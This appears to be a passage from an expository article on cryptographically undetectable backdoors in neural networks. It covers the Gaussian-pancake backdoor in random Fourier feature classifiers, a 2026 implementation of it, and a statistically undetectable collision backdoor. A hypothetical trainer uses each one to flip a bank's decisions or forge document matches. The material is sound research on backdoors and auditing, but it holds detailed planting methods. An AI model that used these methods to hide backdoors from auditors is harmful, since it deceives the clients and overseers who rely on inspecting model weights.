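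Here $\operatorname{sgn}$ is $+1$ for a positive sum and $-1$ for a negative one. The input $x$ and each weight vector $g_i$ are lists of $d$ numbers. The entries of $g_i$ are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The inner product $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The offset $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. I'll call the sum $\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i$ the phase. It is measured in turns around a circle, so only its fractional part affects the cosine.

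Training chooses only the output weights $w_i$. The backdoor works with any method of fitting a linear classifier, including methods that certify the classifier against small changes to its own inputs. The number of features, $m$, has to be large enough for the cosines to approximate the kernel well. For an approximation error of $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, $m$ grows in proportion to $d\log(d/\varepsilon\delta)/\varepsilon^2$.

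### Gaussian pancakes

The dishonest trainer changes only how it draws the weight vectors. It picks a secret vector $\omega$, which will be the backdoor key, and draws each $g_i$ so that

$$\langle g_i,\omega\rangle=k_i+\tfrac12+e_i,$$

where $k_i$ is a whole number that varies from one feature to the next and $e_i$ is a tiny error. In every direction perpendicular to $\omega$, the weights are ordinary Gaussian noise.

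Without a backdoor, the weight vectors form a round cloud of points. The backdoored cloud has the same overall shape, but its points lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to the key $\omega$, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The distance between layers is 1 divided by the length of the key. In 100 dimensions the construction uses a key of length 20, so the layers are 0.05 apart. The cloud's standard deviation is 1, so about 80 layers lie within two standard deviations of its centre.

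An auditor who knew the key's direction could project the weights onto it and see the layers. If her direction is off by three degrees, the projection mixes in noise from other directions with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is as wide as the gap between layers and blurs them almost completely. In 100 dimensions, the probability that a random direction falls within three degrees of the key is below $10^{-100}$.

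### What the hardness rests on

That calculation covers only an auditor who guesses directions. To rule out every efficient method, Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). It descends from Learning With Errors, the problem of recovering a secret list of whole numbers $s$ from many values of $\langle a,s\rangle+e \bmod q$, where the lists $a$ are random and public and each value contains a small error $e$. Without the errors, routine linear algebra would recover $s$. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024; first presented in 2005) showed that an efficient algorithm for Learning With Errors would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for two long-studied lattice problems.

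One of these is GapSVP, the gap version of the shortest vector problem. Given a lattice and a length $\ell$, the task is to decide whether the lattice's shortest nonzero vector is shorter than $\ell$ or has length at least $\alpha\ell$, where $\alpha$ is polynomial in the dimension. The other is SIVP, the shortest independent vectors problem, where the task is to find a full set of linearly independent lattice vectors within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible.

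Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole numbers with real ones. A CLWE sample is a pair $(y,z)$, in which $y$ is a Gaussian vector and

$$z=\gamma\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1.$$

The secret $s$ is now a vector of length 1, $\gamma$ is a scaling factor of at least $2\sqrt d$, and $e$ is a small Gaussian error. The task is to distinguish such pairs from pairs in which $z$ is uniformly random. Bruna and colleagues proved that this is as hard as the two lattice problems, again by a quantum reduction. They point out that their result may also offer a new route for quantum attacks on lattices.

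Pancakes come from keeping only the samples whose $z$ is close to a chosen value. Bruna and colleagues keep those with $z$ near 0, so the remaining vectors $y$ lie in layers where $\gamma\langle y,s\rangle$ is close to a whole number. Their proof works equally well for other values. Goldwasser and colleagues use $\tfrac12$, because a shift by a whole number of turns would leave the cosines unchanged. The key is then $\omega=\gamma s$.

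The white-box theorem therefore assumes that at least one of two lattice problems, GapSVP and SIVP, has no efficient quantum algorithm. The assumption concerns the worst case, so a method that broke CLWE on random instances would lead to a solution for every lattice. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) later gave a direct reduction from Learning With Errors to CLWE. Together with earlier work, this means that CLWE is hard even if the lattice problems are hard only for classical computers.

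### How the key flips the decision

To activate an input, Snoogle adds the key to it. This shifts the phase of feature $i$ by $\langle g_i,\omega\rangle$, which is a whole number of turns plus a half turn. Whole turns don't change a cosine, and a half turn reverses its sign. For example, a feature with a phase of 0.10 has the value $\cos(0.2\pi)\approx0.81$. If the key shifts the phase by 3.5 turns to 3.60, the value becomes $\cos(7.2\pi)\approx-0.81$.

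The shifts differ from feature to feature, but every one includes the half turn. A toy network with three features shows the effect on the decision, leaving out the small errors $e_i$:

| Output weight | Phase before | Cosine before | Shift | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 3.5 | −0.81 |
| 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.5 | 0.31 |
| −0.64 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.5 | −0.59 |

Adding the key changes the weighted sum from about −1.01 to about +1.01, so a refusal becomes an approval. Subtracting the key would have the same effect. Adding it twice would restore the refusal, because each addition is a half turn and two of them make a full turn.

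With the errors included, the cancellation is slightly imperfect. A shift of 3.501 turns instead of 3.5 gives −0.805 instead of −0.809. In general, an error $e_i$ changes a cosine by at most $2\pi|e_i|$. Write $S(x)$ for the weighted sum, scale the output weights so that their squares add up to 1, and let $\tau$ be the largest error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\bigl|S(x+\omega)+S(x)\bigr|\le 2\pi\tau\sqrt m.$$

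The decision flips whenever $|S(x)|$ is larger than the right-hand side. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that $|S(x)|$ has a margin of at least $1/m^a$, for some constant $a$, at every valid input, whether or not the classifier gets that input right. The trainer can make $\tau$ smaller than 1 over any chosen polynomial, and so can always make it small enough. If only some inputs have this margin, the guarantee covers only those. The remaining inputs are so close to the boundary that standard methods for finding adversarial examples should flip their decisions anyway.

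A key that changed every coordinate would be conspicuous, so the trainer builds the pancakes in a smaller number of dimensions, $r=d^{1/c}$ for any constant $c$, and places them at $r$ randomly chosen coordinates. The key is zero at the other coordinates, where the entries of each weight vector are independent Gaussian noise. Activating the backdoor therefore changes $r$ coordinates and moves the input by a distance of $2\sqrt r$. With a million coordinates and $c=3$, it changes 100 of them and moves the input by 20.

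This makes the backdoor easier to find, at least for a network of fixed size. The lattice problem behind the proof has $r$ dimensions, not $d$, because anyone trying to solve it could add the extra Gaussian coordinates themselves. For an image with 150,528 colour values, $c=2$ gives about 388 dimensions, but $c=3$ gives only about 53, which lattice algorithms can handle on an ordinary computer. The theorem is still correct for $c=3$, because $r$ grows with $d$, but it gives no protection for an image of this size.

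### Why no efficient test finds the backdoor

The proof of white-box undetectability uses a distinguisher between backdoored and clean networks to tell pancakes from Gaussian noise. Someone receives $m$ vectors, which are either all Gaussian or all drawn from pancakes with the same secret key, and wants to know which. They use the vectors as the first layer of a network, draw the offsets $b_i$, train the output weights on the data as usual, and give the finished network to the distinguisher.

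The resulting network is exactly what Train produces if the vectors were Gaussian, and exactly what Backdoor produces if they were drawn from the pancake distribution. A distinguisher that can tell the two kinds of network apart can therefore tell the two kinds of vectors apart with the same advantage. Any efficient distinguisher with more than a negligible advantage would break CLWE, and with it the lattice assumption.

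Building the network never requires the key, so the proof works for any training data and any efficient way of fitting the output layer. For the same reason, the proof still holds when the distinguisher is given everything the client might ask for, including the training data, the offsets and all the weights.

The result covers the spectral tests developed to catch poisoned training data. These tests look for directions in which a set of vectors varies more than it should. Pancakes have no such direction, because the layers are so closely spaced, and the trainer fills them in such proportions, that the variance along the key differs from 1 only by an amount that shrinks exponentially as $r$ grows. Averages of third and fourth powers match those of a Gaussian just as closely. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite earlier results on closely related problems, which show that methods using only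 averages over the samples need more than polynomial effort. Those results don't depend on lattices, so they are separate evidence that whole families of tests fail.

The backdoor is white-box undetectable but not statistically undetectable, because a polynomial number of weight vectors contains enough information to identify the key. An auditor with unlimited computing time could find the key by trying every direction until the layers appeared.

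### Why an honest training run is no protection

A suspicious bank might demand the random numbers that Snoogle used. These would not help, because they are the weight vectors and offsets, which the bank can already read, and a weight vector contains no record of how it was drawn.

A cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data wouldn't help either, since Snoogle tampers only with the random numbers. The proof would also have to cover where those numbers came from, a defence discussed in a later section.

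### An implementation from 2026

The 2022 paper contained no code. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation of the construction built with standard scientific Python software. The main experiment used inputs with 64 coordinates, a key with 10 nonzero coordinates, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean one 68.4%, so the backdoor did not visibly reduce accuracy.

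Adding the key changed 86.9% of the model's decisions, although under the theorem it should change nearly all of them. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to the size of the errors $e_i$. Their software had set the tolerance to $\tau=0.1$, the largest value that met its other requirements. This makes $\tau\sqrt m$ about 3.5, which is far too large for the margin argument. With $\tau=0.001$, the key changed 99.8% or 99.9% of decisions, depending on how they sampled the weights. They also found that the 2022 proof does not carefully justify its choice of precision. This gap in the proof is harmless because the trainer can always choose a smaller $\tau$.

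They then compared the backdoored model with a clean one using six tests, three on the weights and three on the models' behaviour. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really none, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference. These are the results with the original tolerance:

| Test | Applied to | Result |
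|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison with a Gaussian | Weights | p = 0.394 |
| Shapiro–Wilk test of normality | Weights | p = 0.178 |
| Count of unusually large or small eigenvalues | Weights | None found |
| Distribution of output scores | Behaviour | p = 0.081 |
| Share of inputs given each label | Behaviour | p = 0.737 |
| Shape of the distribution of confidence margins | Behaviour | p = 0.306 |

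No test found a difference, including those with a tolerance of 0.001. Collins and colleagues repeated one weight test and one behaviour test at ten settings, with up to 128 input coordinates and up to 40 nonzero coordinates in the key. The lowest p-values were 0.120 for the weights and 0.076 for behaviour. They expected detection to become easier as the key involved a larger share of the coordinates, but saw no such trend. The 2022 proof suggests that detection should instead become harder, since a key with more nonzero coordinates corresponds to a lattice problem in more dimensions.

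These results are much weaker evidence than the reduction, because the experiments cover only six tests and the reduction covers every efficient test, including ones nobody has thought of. Those six were also unlikely to succeed. The eigenvalue count is a spectral test, and the other two weight tests check whether the weights follow a bell curve, which pancake weights do in nearly every direction except the secret one. A key with only two nonzero coordinates would usually pass all three weight tests, even though an auditor could find it by trying a few hundred angles for each of the 2,016 pairs of coordinates.

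Collins and colleagues ran the same tests on pairs of clean models and again found no differences. This shows only that the tests raise few false alarms, although the researchers present it as a check that the tests were sensitive enough. Measuring sensitivity would require a model with a flaw that a good test should catch.

The reduction describes what happens as the dimensions grow and guarantees nothing about a key with 10 nonzero coordinates. Collins and colleagues say they chose their sizes for convenience and that nobody should treat them as cryptographically secure. They also did not test auditors who choose each query based on earlier answers. The study does show that planting this backdoor takes ordinary programming skill and no special cryptographic software.

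### What the key is worth

The construction applies only to networks with a single hidden layer of untrained random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks, based on a different hard problem, with the same limit. Ankur Moitra, a machine learning researcher at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that he hoped the work would be "a steppingstone toward deeper and more complicated models".

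The inputs also have to be lists of real numbers that still make sense after small additions. This is true of pixel values and incomes, but not of a yes-or-no field on a loan form.

Using the backdoor is risky for Snoogle too, because anyone who has a single activated application and its original can work out the key. Collins and colleagues add that a bank that keeps its records might notice the same offset in unrelated applications. The proof covers inspecting the model but not the inputs that people later submit to it.

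A more serious objection is that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor gives the key holder. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa report this observation, made by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The 2022 paper had not examined this possibility. It compared the backdoor with natural adversarial examples using the general distance of about $\sqrt d$, but in these particular networks natural adversarial examples are much closer to the original input.

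The footnote that credits Christ and Gunn contains no argument, but the formula for the classifier suggests one. Suppose an attacker moves an input by a distance of $\tfrac12$ in a direction chosen without looking at the weights. Each phase then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a turn, so the new cosines have a correlation of less than 1% with the old ones. Unless the new input lies near some training examples, its label is close to a coin toss. An attacker who has the model can check the label and try other directions until it changes.

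A change of $\tfrac12$ is far smaller than the backdoor needs, because the key has length $2\sqrt r$, or 20 for a key with 100 nonzero coordinates. The attacker can even put the whole change into one coordinate. Rescaling the inputs or the weights doesn't help the trainer, because it changes both distances by the same factor. This calculation is rough and not a theorem, but the 2026 experiments fit it. When Collins and colleagues added a random fake key instead of the real one, 48.9% of decisions changed, which they took as evidence that the backdoor responds specifically to its key. That rate also means that an attacker who tried ten unrelated fake keys would fail to change a given decision only about once in 800 cases, if the tries were independent.

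None of this contradicts the proof of undetectability. The search should succeed equally often on clean and backdoored networks, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The bank still can't find out from the weights whether Snoogle tampered with them.

The key also keeps some practical value because it works on the first attempt and without access to the model, so Snoogle's friends need to submit only one application. Someone with neither the key nor the model could only make a random change, which would work about half the time. But an attacker who has the weights, or who can send the bank unlimited trial applications, has little reason to buy the key.

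The observation also weakens the argument that undetectable backdoors make robustness impossible to certify. The argument assumes an honest training procedure whose classifiers have no adversarial examples within the distance that the backdoor changes an input. But honest networks of random cosines have many adversarial examples at that distance, so a certifier that read the weights could correctly reject clean and backdoored networks alike without breaking any cryptographic assumption. The argument would apply to auditors who read the weights only if someone could plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in an otherwise robust model.

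Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa define a backdoor's strength by how much better the key holder can do than any efficient attacker who has the full model but not the key. By this definition, the random Fourier backdoor has a strength of less than one.

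## Can the weights look clean even to an auditor with unlimited computing power?

The random Fourier backdoor hides its key only from auditors with limited computing time, and the key gives its holder less power than a capable outsider already has. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, which Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, improves on both points. Their backdoor changes the distribution of the weights so little that no test can reliably detect it, however long the test runs. If certain lattice problems are hard, only the key holder can efficiently change an input while keeping the output almost the same. But this is a different kind of control from the Fourier backdoor's, since it can't turn a refusal into an approval, and the theorem covers an unusual class of networks.

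### Which networks the theorem covers

The network takes an input $x$, a list of $n$ whole numbers, and multiplies it by an $m \times n$ matrix $A$, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The remaining layers, $g$, process the resulting shorter list, so the output is $F(x)=g(Ax)$. The theorem holds under three constraints.

The entries of $A$ must be independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and training must not change them. The distribution of an honestly generated first layer is therefore known exactly, as with random Fourier features. Engineers use such random projections to reduce the number of dimensions in data, because they roughly preserve the distances between points in any fixed set (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma).

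The remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. For some positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, every pair of lists $u$ and $v$ must satisfy

$$\alpha\|u-v\|\le\|g(u)-g(v)\|\le\beta\|u-v\|.$$

Training can otherwise adjust these layers freely, and there can be many of them. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01, satisfies the rule, but an ordinary ReLU doesn't because it sends every negative number to 0. No later layer may output a shorter list than it receives, since it would then map some distinct lists to the same output. This excludes ordinary classifiers, including the bank's, which reduce each input to a few scores. The constraint suits embedding models, which turn each input into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar inputs.

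Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. Without this rule, anyone could do what the key holder does. Since $A$ has more columns than rows, routine linear algebra gives a nonzero vector $v$ with $Av=0$, and then $x$ and $x+v$ produce identical outputs. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains why both conditions are needed. If the inputs only had to be bounded, an attacker could shrink $v$ to fit. If they only had to be whole numbers, an attacker could enlarge $v$ until rounding its entries hardly mattered. Image files meet both conditions automatically, but if a network accepted arbitrary real numbers, Snoogle would lose its advantage.

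### What the key does

The key is a vector $z$ of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, that the first layer $A$ maps almost to zero ($Az\approx 0$). To activate an input $x$, Snoogle adds $z$ to it. Because $A(x+z)=Ax+Az$, the later layers receive almost the same list as they do for $x$, and they multiply the small difference by at most $\beta$. The two inputs therefore get nearly the same output, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa call such a pair a collision.

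In an honest network, adding a random vector of signs to $x$ would move $Ax$ by about $\sqrt{mn}$. Suppose a bank uses an embedding model from Snoogle to check whether a scanned document matches the copy on file, and accepts scans whose embeddings are close. Adding $z$ once would change each pixel by one grey level, which is invisible, but Snoogle can add it fifty times. The scan then looks noisy, but its embedding moves by only fifty times a tiny number, so the bank's system would accept the altered scan as a match.

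This power is limited. The second input is always the first plus a multiple of $z$, so Snoogle can't make two documents of its choice collide. If the bank fed the embeddings to a classifier, both scans would normally get the same decision, so the key wouldn't turn a rejected loan application into an approved one. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa leave open whether a trainer could gain stronger kinds of control by similar means. Like the random Fourier backdoor, this one is replicable.

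The backdoor's strength is defined as $\delta_1/\delta_0$, the ratio of two distances between outputs. For every input, the key holder can find a different input whose output is within $\delta_0$ of the original's. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one pair of distinct inputs whose outputs are within $\delta_1$, except with negligible probability, even with the complete model. A strength above 1 therefore means that the key holder can bring outputs closer together than any efficient algorithm can without the key. If outsiders were not limited to efficient algorithms, the strength could never exceed 1, because they could find $z$ by trying every vector.

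### Choosing the secret before the matrix

It is hard to find a vector $z$ that a given random matrix maps close to zero. Snoogle avoids this problem by first choosing $z$ as $n$ random signs and then drawing a matrix that maps $z$ close to zero.

In an honest matrix, the inner product of each row $a_i$ with $z$ typically has size about $\sqrt n$. Snoogle wants every inner product to have size at most $\kappa\sqrt n$, for some small $\kappa$. For each row, it draws a target $b_i$ from the part of the bell curve within this range, then draws the row from the Gaussian distribution conditioned on $\langle a_i,z\rangle=b_i$. It can do this easily by drawing an ordinary Gaussian row and shifting every entry by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the matching entry of $z$, until the inner product equals the target.

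Here is one row with four entries and a target of 0.1:

| Secret sign | Ordinary Gaussian entry | Shifted entry |
|---|---|---|
| + | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| + | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| − | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| + | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The inner product was $0.9-0.4-0.3+1.1=1.3$ and is now $0.6-0.7-0.6+0.8=0.1$. With four entries, each has to move by 0.3. With a million entries, each typically moves by about 0.001, while the entries have a standard deviation of 1.

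If Snoogle made every inner product exactly zero, an auditor with unlimited time could try all $2^n$ sign vectors and know that Snoogle had cheated, because an honest Gaussian matrix cancels none of them exactly. To hide from her, Snoogle must choose $\kappa$ large enough that honest matrices also have sign vectors whose inner products all stay within $\kappa$.

A vector of signs is a solution for $A$ if its inner product with every row is at most $\kappa\sqrt n$ in absolute value, and $N(A)$ is the number of solutions. A given vector of signs meets this bound for one row of an honest matrix with probability $q\approx0.8\kappa$, so it meets it for all $m$ rows with probability $q^m$. The average of $N(A)$ is therefore $2^nq^m$, which is 1 when $q=2^{-n/m}$. Snoogle sets $\kappa$ a constant factor above the value that gives this $q$, where honest matrices have many solutions. $Az$ is then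 smaller for the key than for a typical vector of signs by a factor of roughly $2^{n/m}$.

### Why the planted matrix is slightly different

The planted matrix would be exactly Gaussian if every matrix had the same number of solutions. In fact, Snoogle can arrive at a given matrix by starting from any of its solutions, so a matrix with more solutions is more likely to come up. If $\rho_0$ is the honest probability density and $\rho_1$ the planted one, then

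$$\rho_1(A)=\rho_0(A)\cdot\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb E[N]},$$

where $\mathbb E[N]$ is the average number of solutions over honest matrices.

Suppose half of all honest matrices had 90 solutions and half had 110. Snoogle's method would produce a matrix with 90 solutions 45% of the time and one with 110 solutions 55% of the time. An auditor who counted solutions and guessed "backdoored" whenever she found 110 would have an advantage of 0.05.

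No test could do better in this example, because 0.05 is the total variation distance between the two distributions. In general, the distance is

$$d_{TV}(\rho_0,\rho_1)=\frac12\int|\rho_1(A)-\rho_0(A)|\,dA,$$

and it equals the largest advantage that any distinguisher can achieve, even one with unlimited computing time. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and a distance of 1 means that some test always tells them apart. Here the distance is half the average value of $|N(A)/\mathbb E[N]-1|$, so the backdoor is well hidden if the number of solutions rarely strays far from its average.

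To bound the variation, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa compare $\mathbb E[N^2]$ with $\mathbb E[N]^2$, which means asking how often two vectors are both solutions. Let $\rho$ be the overlap of two vectors of signs, meaning their inner product divided by $n$. If $\rho=0$, the two vectors satisfy a row independently. If not, the chance that both satisfy it rises by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Over $m$ independent rows this becomes $(1-\rho^2)^{-m/2}$, or about $1+m\rho^2/2$ when $m\rho^2$ is small. The average of $\rho^2$ over all pairs is $1/n$, so

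$$\frac{\mathbb E[N^2]}{\mathbb E[N]^2}\approx1+\frac{m}{2n}.$$

The standard deviation of the count is then about $\sqrt{m/2n}$ times its average, so the total variation distance is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$. Nearly all the variation comes from pairs of vectors with almost no overlap, because there are so many of them. The full proof must also handle pairs that overlap a lot, which adds a logarithmic factor to the bound.

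The training procedure for the later layers is the same in both cases and uses only the first layer and the data. Processing two distributions in the same way can't move them further apart, so the distributions of complete networks are at least as close as those of the matrices. This step doesn't need the constraints on later layers or on inputs, which matter only for the claim that the key is useful.

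### An efficient test that does slightly better than guessing

There is also a simple test that comes close to this limit, which is to add up the squares of all the entries in the first layer. For an honest matrix the average total is $mn$. Snoogle has removed nearly all the randomness in one direction from each row, so the average for a planted matrix is lower by about $m$. The total varies by about $\sqrt{2mn}$ from one matrix to the next, so the difference is only about $\sqrt{m/2n}$ standard deviations.

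When $n=1{,}000{,}000$ and $m=1{,}000$, an honest total averages a billion, with a standard deviation of about 45,000. The planted average is 1,000 lower. The best cutoff gives the auditor an advantage of about 0.009.

Such an advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, because $\sqrt{m/n}$ is at least $1/\sqrt n$. The backdoor therefore fails the 2022 definition of white-box undetectability. It still satisfies the 2026 definition of statistical undetectability, which requires only that the distance tend to zero. The random Fourier backdoor satisfies the 2022 definition but fails the 2026 one. An auditor could exploit the small advantage against the first backdoor by ordering many models from Snoogle. In the example, the averages over 18,000 planted models and 18,000 honest ones would differ by about three times the standard deviation of either average, but a bank that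 buys one model gains almost nothing from the test.

### Why finding a secret vector proves nothing

An auditor with unlimited computing power could try all $2^n$ sign vectors and would certainly find $z$. She still couldn't tell whether Snoogle had planted it, which seems odd.

The auditor would also find such vectors in an honest matrix. If Snoogle sets $\kappa$ at two and a half times $2^{-n/m}$, an honest matrix has about $2^m$ solutions on average. For $m=1{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, a planted matrix has about 0.05% more on average, but the count varies by about 2% among honest matrices. The auditor therefore learns very little from a complete list of solutions about which kind of matrix she has.

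Even if the auditor knew that Snoogle had planted a key, she couldn't tell from the list which solution it was, because, given the matrix, each solution is equally likely to be the one Snoogle started from. Almost the only difference between an honest model and a backdoored one is what the trainer knows.

Honest networks of this kind therefore contain the same weakness, and any true certificate for one would have to record that collisions exist. Even in principle, no certifier can tell honest networks from backdoored ones with more than a small advantage of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. *ServeGuard* (2026), a proposal for confining hidden channels in models, cites both computational and statistical undetectability as reasons to move from detection to defence.

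### Why users can't find one

A solution gives each column of the matrix a plus or a minus so that the plus columns and the minus columns have nearly equal totals in every row. With one row, this is the number partitioning problem, where the goal is to split a list of numbers into two groups whose sums are as close as possible. Extremely good splits exist, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently.

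A natural method is to go through the columns one at a time and give each the sign that keeps the running total shorter. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* finds that the length of the total settles at around $0.63m$, however many columns there are. With $n=1{,}000{,}000$ and $m=1{,}000$, that is about 630, compared with about 32,000 for random signs. The method therefore shrinks $Az$ by a factor of about 50, whereas Snoogle's key shrinks it by a factor of around $2^{1000}$. Allowing entries from $-B$ to $B$, instead of only signs, shrinks $Az$ by about another factor of $B$. Bogdanov and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that no method that fixes each sign before seeing the next column can do substantially better.

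The evidence against cleverer methods comes from lattice problems. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, show how to use any algorithm that finds such vectors to find short vectors in an arbitrary lattice. They start with a basis for the lattice, a set of vectors whose whole-number combinations make up all its points. They then draw many long Gaussian vectors, write each in terms of the basis and keep only the fractional parts of the coefficients. If the Gaussian is wide enough, these fractional parts are almost perfectly random, whatever the lattice. Each vector's fractional parts become one column of the matrix given to the algorithm. A variant of the method produces Gaussian entries instead.

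Suppose the algorithm returns signs that make the columns nearly cancel. Summing the original Gaussian vectors with those signs gives a point very close to the lattice, because the signs are whole numbers and the fractional parts have almost cancelled. A small correction turns it into an exact lattice point that is shorter than the vectors in the starting basis. An algorithm that worked on random matrices would therefore find shorter vectors in every lattice, including the hardest ones. CLWE, the assumption behind the random Fourier backdoor, rests on the hardness of the same kind of lattice problem.

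The 2026 theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a nonzero vector $x$ of bounded whole numbers for which every entry of $Ax$ is below $1/m^{\varepsilon}$ in size, where $\varepsilon$ is any positive constant. If an honest matrix has a million columns and $z$ is a vector of random signs, each entry of $Az$ is typically about 1,000 in size. The assumption therefore rules out efficiently shrinking every entry by much more than a factor of 1,000. The simple method achieves a factor of 50, and the assumption does not rule out factors between 50 and 1,000.

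The assumption applies to honest matrices, but users receive a planted one. A total variation distance of 0.03 doesn't by itself rule out an algorithm that succeeds on 3% of planted matrices and on no honest ones. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa rule out such an algorithm with a stricter measure, the Rényi divergence, which is the logarithm of $\mathbb E[N^2]/\mathbb E[N]^2$. If this divergence is small, an algorithm that succeeds with probability $p$ on planted matrices must succeed with probability at least about $p^2$ on honest ones, which would contradict the assumption unless $p$ is negligible.

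A collision in the network's output must also come from a near-collision in the first layer, because the later layers can't shrink a distance by more than a factor of $\alpha$. Subtracting the two colliding inputs then gives a vector that, by assumption, nobody can find. If the later layers could compress their input, users might find collisions there without attacking the first layer.

### Large networks and small ones

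The strength that the theorem guarantees is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt n\,m^{1/2+\varepsilon}}.$$

It grows exponentially with the compression ratio $n/m$, while the distance between clean and backdoored networks falls as the ratio rises. Stronger compression in the first layer therefore helps Snoogle in both respects. The table compares a large network with the much smaller one that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa built. The table omits constants, logarithms, $\varepsilon$ and the effect of later layers.

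| | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, $n$ | 1,000,000 | 784 |
| Rows in the first layer, $m$ | 1,000 | 256 |
| Distance, $\sqrt{m/n}$ | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Compression factor, $2^{n/m}$ | $2^{1000}\approx10^{301}$ | 8 |
| Guaranteed strength | $10^{296}$ | 0.02 |

For the large network, an auditor judging whether a single model is clean would be right at most about 51.5% of the time if clean and backdoored models were equally likely. The strength is so large that it would remain large after many later layers. With a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, each layer can reduce the strength by a factor of 100. Even 32 such layers would leave a strength of about $10^{232}$ if their weight matrices preserved distances perfectly.

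These figures assume extremely precise arithmetic. To make $Az$ smaller by a factor of $2^{1000}$, the weights need around 1,000 binary digits, but the ordinary 32-bit format keeps only 24. In a straightforward implementation, rounding errors would stop the cancellation after about seven decimal digits. Snoogle's collisions would still be far closer than any the simple method could find, but a network running on real hardware would fall far short of the theoretical figures.

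For the small network, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. A distance of 0.57 would allow a very useful test, and at a strength below 1 the key holder has no proven advantage. No value of $\kappa$ satisfies both halves of the theorem at this size. Snoogle needs $\kappa$ to be at least about 0.15 to keep the backdoor statistically hidden, but the hardness assumption applies only when $\kappa$ is below about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.036.

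More inputs wouldn't help if $m$ grew in proportion, because the theorem requires $m/n$ to tend to zero. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan note that their hardness proof doesn't cover a fixed ratio either. In *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) worked out how the number of solutions is distributed at a fixed ratio, for matrices of random signs instead of Gaussian numbers. The count divided by its average follows a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is a bell curve), and its spread doesn't shrink as the matrix grows. An auditor with unlimited time would therefore keep a fixed advantage.

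The auditor still couldn't be sure. Abbe and colleagues also proved that when $\kappa$ is above the threshold at which solutions appear, if a test's false-alarm rate tends to zero, so does the share of planted matrices it catches. Below the threshold, honest matrices almost never have a solution, so finding one would be strong evidence that somebody had planted it.

### Experiments outside the theorem's range

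The small network was an embedding model for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, each 28 by 28 pixels. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa froze its 256-by-784 first layer and penalised the later layers during training for distorting distances. The network could still learn something useful under these constraints, since a simple classifier using its embeddings got about 89% of test pictures right, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models.

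They then added an enlarged copy of $z$ to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than a different boot's embedding was. To make room for the pattern, they first had to make all the pictures greyer, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%. They didn't estimate the total variation distance for this network, so the demonstration shows that the key works but not that the backdoor is undetectable in the weights.

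In a second set of experiments, they took single matrices with 100 columns, planted a solution with a very small $\kappa$, and tried to find a vector that did as well. One method simply picked the shortest column. The others were the column-by-column method and a method that takes a random vector that the matrix cancels exactly and rounds each entry to a sign. They ran each of these two 100 times and kept the best result. The table gives the reported size of $Az$:

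| Rows, $m$ | Planted solution | Shortest column | Column by column | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\cdot10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $2.6\cdot10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | $3.3\cdot10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The best vectors found were hundreds of millions of times worse than the planted one. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa put the strength at roughly $10^9$, far more than the theorem guarantees at this size.

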